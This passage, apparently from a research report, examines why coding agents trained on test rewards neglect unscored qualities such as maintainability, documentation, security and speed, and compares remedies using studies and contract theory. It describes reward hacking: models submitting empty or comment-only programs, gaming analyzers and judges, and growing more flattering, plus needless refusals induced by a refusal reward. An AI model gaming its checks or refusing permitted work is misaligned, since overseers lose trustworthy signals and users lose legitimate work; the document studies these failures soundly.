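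These figures don't contradict METR's, because the developers chose which jobs to give the agent and could have the work revised before merging it. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample, 45.1 per cent of the merged agent changes needed revision, which the merge rate doesn't show. Of these revisions, 47.7 per cent fixed bugs, 29.0 per cent updated documentation and 27.1 per cent restructured code. People's own changes needed revision nearly as often (41.5 per cent), so some revision is a normal part of writing software.

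You can't learn much about quality from rejections either. Ehsani and colleagues looked for the main reason behind each of 600 rejected changes. In 38 per cent of cases, nobody had meaningfully reviewed the change before it was closed, and in another 23 per cent it duplicated other work. Failed builds or tests accounted for 17 per cent. Their list of reasons has no separate entry for badly written code.

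The clearest evidence that owners merge work without knowing its quality comes from attempts by agents to make software faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,262 such changes. Acceptance depended largely on the agent's record in the same project, and rose from 31–37 per cent to 70 per cent as that record improved. Changes that came with tests were no more likely to be accepted than those without.

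The researchers then ran 30 of the merged changes. Only 18 delivered the intended improvement, 3 helped less than claimed, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the program down. In 14 of the 30, the new code behaved differently from the old on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The sample included only merged changes that altered a test, so the proportions may not hold for all merged work. But the results show that even the people who own the code can miss faults when they only read it.

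Some qualities therefore need a trial as well as a review. The invoice company could time the export on a realistic customer account. It could also have someone in support answer a question using only the documentation, or time a developer making a small change to the finished code.

### Results on newer models

The newest model METR tested dates from September 2025, and test scores have risen a great deal since. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that the leading system had reached 97 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026. OpenAI had already stopped using the benchmark, partly because its problems increasingly appear in models' training data. Tests that nearly every change passes can no longer show which code is better.

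Kadam also tested thirteen current models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on several qualities. More capable models wrote more maintainable and more secure code, but not more efficient code. But on SusVibes, a set of tasks from real projects, the leading agents still wrote code that worked but was insecure about four times out of ten.

Maintainability may also worsen as an agent builds on its own work. Kadam describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The code's structure deteriorated in 77 per cent of runs, and the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as that in 473 open-source projects. Instructions to write good code improved the initial code but did not slow the decline.

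That last result is discouraging for METR's hope for better prompting, and so are Kadam's own experiments. With one attempt per task, a general instruction to write high-quality code increased the number of maintainability problems that automated checkers found by 4.0 to 7.1 per thousand lines for each of the four models tested. Ratings by two language models barely changed. But the original prompts already named the quality each task was meant to test, so the instruction had less to add. METR's reviewers were also looking for faults such as breaches of a project's documentation rules, and a request to follow those rules is much more specific than a request for quality.

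A benchmark from June 2026 comes closest to repeating METR's review on a newer model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 maintainers write down what they would require before merging a change. The software company Hyrax reports in *FrontierCode* (2026) that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4 per cent on the hardest subset. This figure can't be compared directly with METR's. Cognition selected those tasks for difficulty, so some of the failures may be programs that don't work at all. A language model also does the grading, using the maintainers' criteria.

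### Whether training on tests caused the faults

When work passes its tests but fails review, the tests have left something out, but this doesn't show that training on test scores made the agent neglect it. An agent might write poor documentation because it never learned the project's conventions, because nobody asked for documentation, or because it had only one attempt. METR's baseline also used human changes that projects had already accepted, and the first drafts of those changes might have done worse.

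The causal explanation is still plausible, because developers commonly train coding agents on tests, and *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* advises using other signals only to supplement tests. But METR didn't know what rewards were used to train the models it studied.

A proper test would train copies of one base model on rewards that differ in a single quality. It would repeat each run several times, because training results vary by chance. Reviewers would compare the unscored qualities of the finished work, including work by the base model, as researchers have done with rubric-trained models in medicine. They should compare the copies on tasks that all of them solved, because a model that solves more tasks will usually be solving harder ones, where good code may be more difficult to write.

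Few studies collect the necessary measurements. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code. Of the 124 that changed the model's training, 114 measured correctness but only 15 measured any other quality that the training did not target. Kadam found no study that treated the known side effects of reinforcement learning, such as longer output and exploitation of tests, as effects on code quality. One person conducted the review with help from language models, so the counts may contain errors, but they would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. Kadam's own reinforcement learning experiment doesn't show how training on tests alone affects code quality, because it rewarded both together and included no tests-only version.

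The study closest to a causal test is about program speed. In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same programming tasks with different rewards. One reward depended only on passing the tests. The full reward also rewarded correct programs for being fast and gave failed programs a little credit for getting further, for example by compiling. A third version rewarded speed but gave no credit for partial progress. The table converts the paper's percentages into counts for the 306 test tasks. "Fast" means faster than a simple version of the program that came with the task.

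| Training reward | Correct programs | Correct and fast | Correct but slow | Slow share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 25 | 9 | 26% |
| Tests only | 153 | 97 | 56 | 37% |
| Tests and speed | 121 | 95 | 26 | 21% |
| Tests, speed and partial progress | 167 | 142 | 25 | 15% |

Jing and colleagues emphasise that the slow share falls from 37 per cent with the tests-only reward to 15 per cent with the full one. For a user who wants speed, training on tests alone clearly produced a worse model than the full reward did. But the two rewards differ in more than speed. The third version better isolates the effect of rewarding speed, and its slow share was lower than that of the tests-only reward only because it produced fewer slow programs, not because it produced more fast ones. Measuring what speed adds to the full reward would require training a model on tests and partial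 progress without speed, and the paper reports no such run.

Chance may also explain some of the differences. Each reward had only one training run, and small changes had large effects. Removing a bonus of 0.1 for matching an expert's program cut the number of correct programs from 167 to 122.

The results also don't show that training on tests made the model worse at writing fast code. The share of slow programs rose from 26 to 37 per cent, but the first figure is based on only 34 programs, and the trained model was probably solving harder tasks. The number of fast programs nearly quadrupled, as we would expect if correctness and speed are partly complements, since a program has to work before its speed matters. There could still be under-investment in speed, depending on how many fast programs the best reward would have produced. Jing and colleagues did not measure documentation or maintainability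 under any of the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how training on tests affects them.

METR's comparison of models gives some indirect evidence that a high test score doesn't determine the qualities that tests leave unscored. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests about equally often, with 60, 61 and 63 passing changes for the maintainers to review. But GPT-5's code was well behind the other two in quality, and the later Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code than Opus 4.

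This counts against the idea that neglect must get worse as models become better at passing tests. It doesn't show that rewards are harmless, because Anthropic may have changed what it rewarded between the two models. In Wang and Huang's model of effort, a larger budget alone would have raised the test score along with everything else. A change in the effective weights fits the pattern better. Either Anthropic had begun to reward code quality, or the newer model relied less on its reward and more on what it had learned about good code. However, the improvement itself is uncertain, because the reviews covered only about 60 changes per model.

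## How to choose a remedy

A developer whose agent neglects a quality can reward that quality or make the agent rely less on its reward. The developer can also give a reviewer discretion, split the job, reward a broader outcome, or choose an agent that already cares about unscored qualities. The best remedy depends largely on why the quality was missing from the reward.

### Scoring the missing quality

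The obvious remedy is to give the neglected quality a reward weight above zero. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, tried this on Qwen coding models of three sizes. One reward was the share of tests that a program passed. Another used program analysis, which inspects code without running it, and paid 1 if it found no defects and 0 otherwise. A hybrid reward averaged the two. These are the results for the smallest and largest models on tasks where the analysis looked for maintainability problems:

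| Model | Training reward | Passed all tests | No defects found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | None | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| | Tests only | 25% | 17% | 8% |
| | Analysis only | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| | Hybrid | 31% | 96% | 29% |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 59% | 16% | 11% |
| | Tests only | 67% | 15% | 12% |
| | Analysis only | 56% | 94% | 54% |
| | Hybrid | 67% | 92% | 62% |

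When the analysis was the only reward, nearly all of the smallest model's programs had no detected defects, but very few worked. In earlier experiments on another dataset, a model had learned to submit empty programs or only comments. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with a reward for secure code, where a model can avoid writing insecure code by writing no code at all.

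Wang and Huang's model assumes that every quality starts at zero and rises with effort, as documentation does. A score for the absence of defects, however, starts at its maximum, and adding code can only lower it. The 7-billion-parameter model lost little, probably because it could remove the defects and still do the task. With the hybrid reward, it passed the tests as often as when rewarded for passing tests alone.

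Yao and colleagues also provide more direct evidence than the speed experiment that training on tests can cause neglect. They checked programs written for a set of database tasks for SQL injection, a fault that lets an attacker insert commands into a query. The share of the largest model's programs without this fault fell from 88 per cent before training to 6 per cent after training on tests alone. The same training barely changed the maintainability score, so the harm differs greatly between qualities.

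A score covers only what the measure can detect. The maintainability analysis looked for problems such as unreachable code and missing type annotations (labels that show whether a variable holds a number, text or something else). A program can have every annotation and still be badly organized. *SWE-CI* (2026) compared models' solutions with human solutions to the same problems. The models did better on a style checker but worse on an index of maintainability. The human changes were longer, which *SWE-CI* attributes to abstraction and modular structure. A developer who rewarded the style score would mostly be rewarding something the models already do well.

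Kadam found a similar gap when agents repeatedly revised their code in response to an analyzer's warnings. The number of warnings fell, but a language model judging the code rated it lower for every model tested. Suppose the developer in the invoice job rewards a style score at a weight of 1, and the agent learns to raise the score without improving maintainability. The company's loss compared with the first best then rises from 7.1 to 10.1 per cent, because some effort now goes to a fourth quality that is worth nothing.

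One safeguard is to reward secondary qualities only when the program is correct, as *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* recommends where tests are available. Under the hybrid average, a program that runs but does nothing scores 0.5, the same as one that passes every test but has a single security hole. If the reward depends on correctness, the program that does nothing scores zero. The drawback is that an agent that rarely passes the tests will rarely learn anything about the secondary qualities.

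Liu and colleagues used a different condition, in which secure code earned 1, vulnerable code earned 0, and a refusal without code earned 0.8, because models need to refuse malicious requests. On those tasks alone, a model does best to refuse whenever its chance of writing secure code is below 80 per cent. To counteract this, the researchers mixed in ordinary coding problems and basic security questions, where refusing earned nothing, and they report that needless refusals fell overall.

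A developer can also use the score to choose between finished programs instead of training on it. Kadam found that generating several programs and picking the one an analyzer-based ranking placed first did at least as well as prompting, planning, self-revision, a reviewing agent or retrieval in 13 to 16 of 16 comparisons, given the same number of model calls. The comparisons used measures that were not part of the ranking. Selection optimizes for the score less strongly than training does, but on two models the chosen programs failed more hidden tests as the number of candidates grew.

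If a quality can be checked but checking every attempt is too expensive, the developer can check one attempt in ten and give the result ten times the weight. The average reward stays the same, so a risk-neutral agent has the same incentive, but it learns more slowly because the reward is noisier. (GRPO's rescaling of rewards would partly undo this weighting.) With any method, the warning sign is a score that improves while an independent measure of the same quality doesn't, so the developer has to keep at least one such measure out of the reward.

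### Weakening the reward

If nobody can score the neglected quality, the developer can reward the others less. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the result about weak bonuses to a self-driving car. In their example, the developer may need to reward speed less than it could so that a much less reliable reward for cooperative driving has its full effect.

In the invoice job, reducing the weight on tests from 2 to 1.2 lowers the loss from 7.1 to 4.6 per cent. Reducing every weight by the same factor would have no effect under GRPO. The developer could make the agent follow the reward less closely overall by stopping training earlier or penalising departures from the untrained model's behaviour.

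Both options also lose some of what the model learns in training. In the medical experiment, a penalty strong enough to restore most of the lost appropriateness also removed most of the gain in coverage. When this remedy fails, both the scored and unscored qualities stay near their untrained levels. It is therefore better suited to a model that can already do the job than to one that still has to learn it.

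### Giving a reviewer discretion

The example of the garage whose mechanics recommended unnecessary repairs comes from Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*. They study employers who combine an objective measure, such as repairs completed, with a bonus that depends on a manager's judgement. The manager can take a misleading diagnosis into account even though no contract could define one.

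No court can enforce such a bonus, so the employer will pay it only if doing so is worthwhile. Suppose that the bonus is 100 and that the arrangement is worth 15 a year more to the employer than the best contract using objective measures alone. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, 15 a year is worth 150, so the employer pays the 100 to preserve the arrangement. If a better objective measure reduces the advantage to 7 a year, that advantage is worth only 70, and the employer would do better to break the promise. Workers who foresee this won't respond to the bonus. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy show that good objective measures can make discretionary bonuses unworkable in this way, though in other cases the two work only in combination.

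Discretion should be easier to use with AI than with employees, because the training program applies whatever score the reviewer gives and doesn't depend on the model's trust. In the medical experiment, asking the judge for one overall score worked about as well as grouping the criteria. A reviewer with discretion can also penalise a fault that nobody anticipated, which a fixed list can't do.

But reviewers can only judge what they notice, and training will exploit any consistent weakness in their judgement. Users' discretionary ratings, for example, made GPT-4o more flattering. Kadam's review lists judges' scores and analyzers' warnings among the signals that models can easily game. A company can detect this failure when reviewers outside the training process stop agreeing with the reviewer used in training. Human reviewers are also too slow to score every training attempt, so their discretion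 is more practical when the company decides whether to accept the finished work.

### Splitting the job

If the company assigned tests, documentation and maintainability to three separate agents, each with 30 units of effort, no agent would have to divide its effort among qualities, and the company would get the first-best result whatever the reward weights were.

*Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) describes Holmström's version of this advice for organisations, in which an employer gives easily measured tasks to people with strong incentives and hard-to-measure tasks to others. The paper notes that this advice is limited because some jobs consist of a single decision about where resources should go. Someone still has to decide that each agent gets 30 units, and that person needs to know the first best.

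Documentation is fairly easy to separate, because another agent can write it once the code exists. Maintainability is not easy to separate, because a second agent would have to restructure the first agent's code and might break it. Splitting the work also adds a new quality at each handover, such as whether the documentation still uses the right column names after the code has changed them. Faults of this kind, which no single agent was responsible for, are the usual sign of a bad split.

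Alternatively, the company can have a developer design the export's structure and let the agent fill it in, or have the developer tidy the code afterwards. The developer's share of the work could be small, since METR roughly estimated that it took 26 minutes to repair a change that had passed its tests. But this only helps if someone does the work. As agents produce more changes, reviewers may start to approve them without reading them closely, and the company may not notice until later changes begin to take longer.

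### Rewarding a broader outcome

A developer could reward the outcome that all the qualities contribute to, instead of trying to list them. Economists call the extreme version *selling the firm to the agent*. The agent pays the owner a fixed sum and keeps all the returns, so the agent bears the full loss from neglecting anything that affects them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that this achieves the first best when the agent alone knows what the project will cost, is indifferent to risk, and can afford the price.

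An AI system seems to meet the last two conditions better than most people do, because ordinary reinforcement learning is indifferent to risk and a model doesn't have to raise any money. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that selling the firm to an AI amounts to giving it the true human utility function, which is the original problem. They make a more modest, practical suggestion that a system that tags photographs on a social network could also be rewarded for the size of the network, advertising revenue, employee retention, and the absence of bad publicity. They think that Google's tagging of Black people as gorillas probably hurt the company on all these measures, though nobody had written a rule against it.

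Any one piece of work has a small, delayed effect on broad outcomes. Suppose that good documentation for the export prevents 5 support calls a month, while the monthly total varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of 50. To detect the difference at two standard errors, the company would need about 800 months of data with the good documentation and another 800 without it. With this much noise, learning from the outcome can be impossible in practice.

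Rewarding a broader outcome also gives the agent more ways to improve it. An agent rewarded for fewer support calls could hide the telephone number. A company's revenue is still a proxy for what its customers want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research suggesting that optimising a social network for clicks can damage long-term engagement. This remedy is failing if the outcome improves for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

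A middle course would be to simulate the later outcome. For maintainability, the developer could have a second agent make several typical changes to the finished export and reward the first agent according to how many succeed. The reward would then reflect how hard the export will be to maintain, at least for the changes included in the test.

### Choosing an agent with the right bias

All of these remedies change the reward or the job. The company could instead look for an agent that would do the unscored work anyway. Chaigneau and Sahuguet show that an agent biased towards the poorly measured quality can be better than one whose aims match the company's exactly.

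In their model, a manager divides one unit of resources, putting a share a into profit and the rest into environmental work. The firm's preferred share, in the absence of further information, is a\*, and the manager's is α. Departing from these shares costs the firm and the manager more the further the choice is from them, at rates k and c. The manager privately learns how productive each use will be and how strongly each measure will respond. If the firm pays b₁ and b₂ for each unit of the two measures, the manager chooses

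a = α + (b₁ε₁ − b₂ε₂)/c,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the responses of the measures. The firm wants the manager to act on this private knowledge, so it pays more for the measure that tracks real output better. This pulls the average allocation towards profit. Paying more for the environmental measure would restore the balance, but would also encourage the manager to raise a number that has little to do with the environment.

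Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be the correlations between each measure's response and the real productivity. If all these quantities vary equally, with a standard deviation of 1, the best manager for the firm has

α = a\* − (ρ₁ − ρ₂)/(3c + k).

With ρ₁ = 0.9, ρ₂ = 0.1, c = k = 1 and a\* = 0.5, the best α is 0.3. An aligned manager would earn about 0.32 per unit of the first measure and 0.18 per unit of the second, and would put 63 per cent into profit on average. The biased manager earns 0.35 and 0.15 and puts in exactly 50 per cent. The bias cancels the incentives' pull towards profit, so the firm can pay more for the good measure. The gain over having no incentives rises from 0.152 to 0.165, which is a small benefit.

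The aligned manager is better if the manager knows nothing that the firm doesn't, if both measures are worthless, or if both reveal output perfectly. None of these conditions holds for a coding agent that has good tests but no measure of maintainability, and that learns things about the code base that the company may not know.

The invoice job shows the same effect. Suppose the agent's own weights on tests, documentation and maintainability are 1, 1.8 and 3, and the company's are all 1. With reward weights of 2, 1.2 and 0 and a λ of 0.5, each effective weight is 1.5, so the agent divides its effort exactly as in the first best. Under the same reward weights, an agent whose own weights matched the company's would lose 7.1 per cent.

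However, the bias has to fit the reward. If λ later falls to 0.25, the biased agent loses 2.7 per cent, compared with 2.0 per cent for the aligned one. It would then spend too much time tidying code, including restructuring that nobody had asked for.

Most companies can't adjust a model's aims this precisely, but they can choose between models. For example, based on METR's reviews, a company that cared about maintainability would have had good reason to prefer Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.

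### Implied terms

People also do unscored work because they understand that a contract includes more than its text. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield return to the robot that ignores a vase in its path and compare it with a human mover under the same contract, which pays for each box and doesn't mention vases. The mover would walk around the vase because the contract contains an *implied term* against breaking it. A mover who broke it might have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation, or feel guilty.

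Courts and the wider community supply the terms a contract leaves out, and both parties can predict those terms reasonably well. A mover, for example, knows that they must avoid breaking things but need not finish the job once the owner has locked the door. In hard cases, the parties can ask a court. This makes people willing to sign contracts they know are incomplete.

To do the same, an AI system would have to predict which actions a community would condemn in a particular situation and count that condemnation against them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that fines or lost business would transfer to machines, but see a closer parallel in guilt and shame, which people feel even when nobody punishes them. They don't propose a fixed list of values, because the right answer varies so much. For instance, the vase might be a sacred object, and the patients waiting for the medical supplies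 in the boxes might believe that breaking it would harm their recovery.

Language models have made the prediction part much easier since 2018. Whether they act on what they can predict is less certain. Stanczak and colleagues argue that norms can fill the gaps in a model's training objective, but they describe context-dependent rules as underexplored and offer no test. The recent evidence on code is only indirect:

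- Yao and colleagues tried simply asking for maintainable code. The share of programs without detected defects rose from 16 to 23 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model and fell from 22 to 19 per cent for the smallest.
- Kadam reports that on SusVibes, most of the agents' working solutions were insecure in the original study, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.
- A review by Patir and colleagues, which Kadam cites, measured a gap between what models know about secure coding and the code they write.

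Security is a good example of an implied term, since hardly any customer would think to ask for software that strangers can't break into. These results suggest that knowing the norm is often not enough. They may understate how well the best current models do, because more capable models write more secure and maintainable code without being told to.

Written rules can do more when they are specific and training reinforces them. Liu and colleagues first trained a model on examples of reasoning that cited the relevant security rules, such as which function to use for loading a certain type of file, and then rewarded it for secure code. They report that the 32-billion-parameter model was safer than OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on cybersecurity benchmarks. This result can't be credited to the rules alone, because the model was also trained with the reward. Rules this detailed are also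 closer to express terms than to implied ones.

An agent can also infer a term that the principal doesn't want. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks a model for a script that sends email and tells it to ignore security, and the model refuses. The refusal may be sensible, but someone testing the script on a private machine would disagree.

To find out how far general principles fill gaps in a task specification, researchers could train copies of a model with the same reward but different written principles, then test them on situations that neither the reward nor the principles mention. A company can run a small version of this test by including something in a trial job that the agent should leave alone, such as a file of customer data it has no reason to touch.

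### The remedies on the invoice job

The next table applies several of these changes to the invoice job, where maintainability would get 30 units of effort in the first best.

| Change | Effort on maintainability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 7.1% |
| Reward a useless proxy for maintainability at 1 | 5.7 | 10.1% |
| Reduce the weight on tests from 2 to 1.2 | 8.4 | 4.6% |
| Halve λ to 0.25 | 15.7 | 2.0% |
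| Score maintainability itself at 1 | 20.2 | 1.6% |
| Score maintainability at 1 and halve λ | 24.6 | 0.5% |

Scoring maintainability gives the best result of any single change, and scoring a bad proxy for it gives the worst. A developer who isn't sure whether a new measure captures maintainability or is a bad proxy may reasonably prefer to lower λ. But the table leaves out the downsides of each change. If halving λ weakened training enough to make the agent more than about 5 per cent less productive at everything, the company would be no better off.

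Wang and Huang claim that wider coverage and better-absorbed aims are *complements*, meaning that each is worth more when the developer has also done the other. Their Corollary 2 expresses this as

∂²L/∂κ∂λ > 0,

where L is the loss and κ is the share of qualities that the reward doesn't cover. They give an intuition for it but no proof.

The sign of the formula implies the opposite of the claim. The benefit of slightly lowering λ is ∂L/∂λ, which increases with κ in the formula. Lowering λ therefore helps most when coverage is poor and less once the developer has improved it, so the two remedies are *substitutes*. The invoice job fits this pattern. Scoring maintainability saves 5.5 percentage points when λ is 0.5, but only 1.5 when λ is 0.25. Halving λ saves 5.1 points before the developer scores maintainability and 1.1 afterwards.

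Wang and Huang's intuition that lowering λ is especially valuable when most qualities are unscored also fits the formula. Chaigneau and Sahuguet reach a matching result for firms, where a manager's bias towards environmental work is worth more the worse the firm measures that work. Wang and Huang also suggest that wider coverage is especially valuable when λ is already low. This can't be right in their model, because an agent with a λ of zero divides its effort perfectly whatever the reward covers.

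A second remedy can still be worth adding. In the invoice job, whichever remedy comes second removes at least 70 per cent of the remaining loss. Wang and Huang's practical advice to plan the two together also still holds, because how much to spend on one depends on how much the other has already achieved. But a developer with a limited budget can start with the cheaper one and shouldn't expect it to make the other more valuable.

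### Matching the remedy to the reason

The comparison assumes that every remedy is available, but which ones are available depends on why the quality was non-contractible. The table below goes through the six reasons in the order a company would test for them.

| Why the reward leaves the quality out | Remedies that can work | Remedy likely to disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody foresaw it | An agent that supplies implied terms; a reviewer free to reject work for any reason | A longer list of criteria |
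| Nobody can describe it clearly | A reviewer's overall judgement; an agent with good standards of its own | Separate points for each feature |
| Nobody can observe it in time | A simulation of later use; an agent biased towards the quality; a weaker reward for everything else | A reviewer who reads the finished work once |
| The user can see it but the scorer can't | Reports from users; the right to reject work on delivery; a judge that sees the work in use | A judge with the same limited view |
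| Checking costs too much | Checks on a random sample; human work on the riskiest part; a weaker reward for everything else | A cheap proxy with a large weight |
| The measure stops tracking it once rewarded | Payment only for correct work; using the measure to select or audit and not to train; splitting the job | A larger weight on the same measure |
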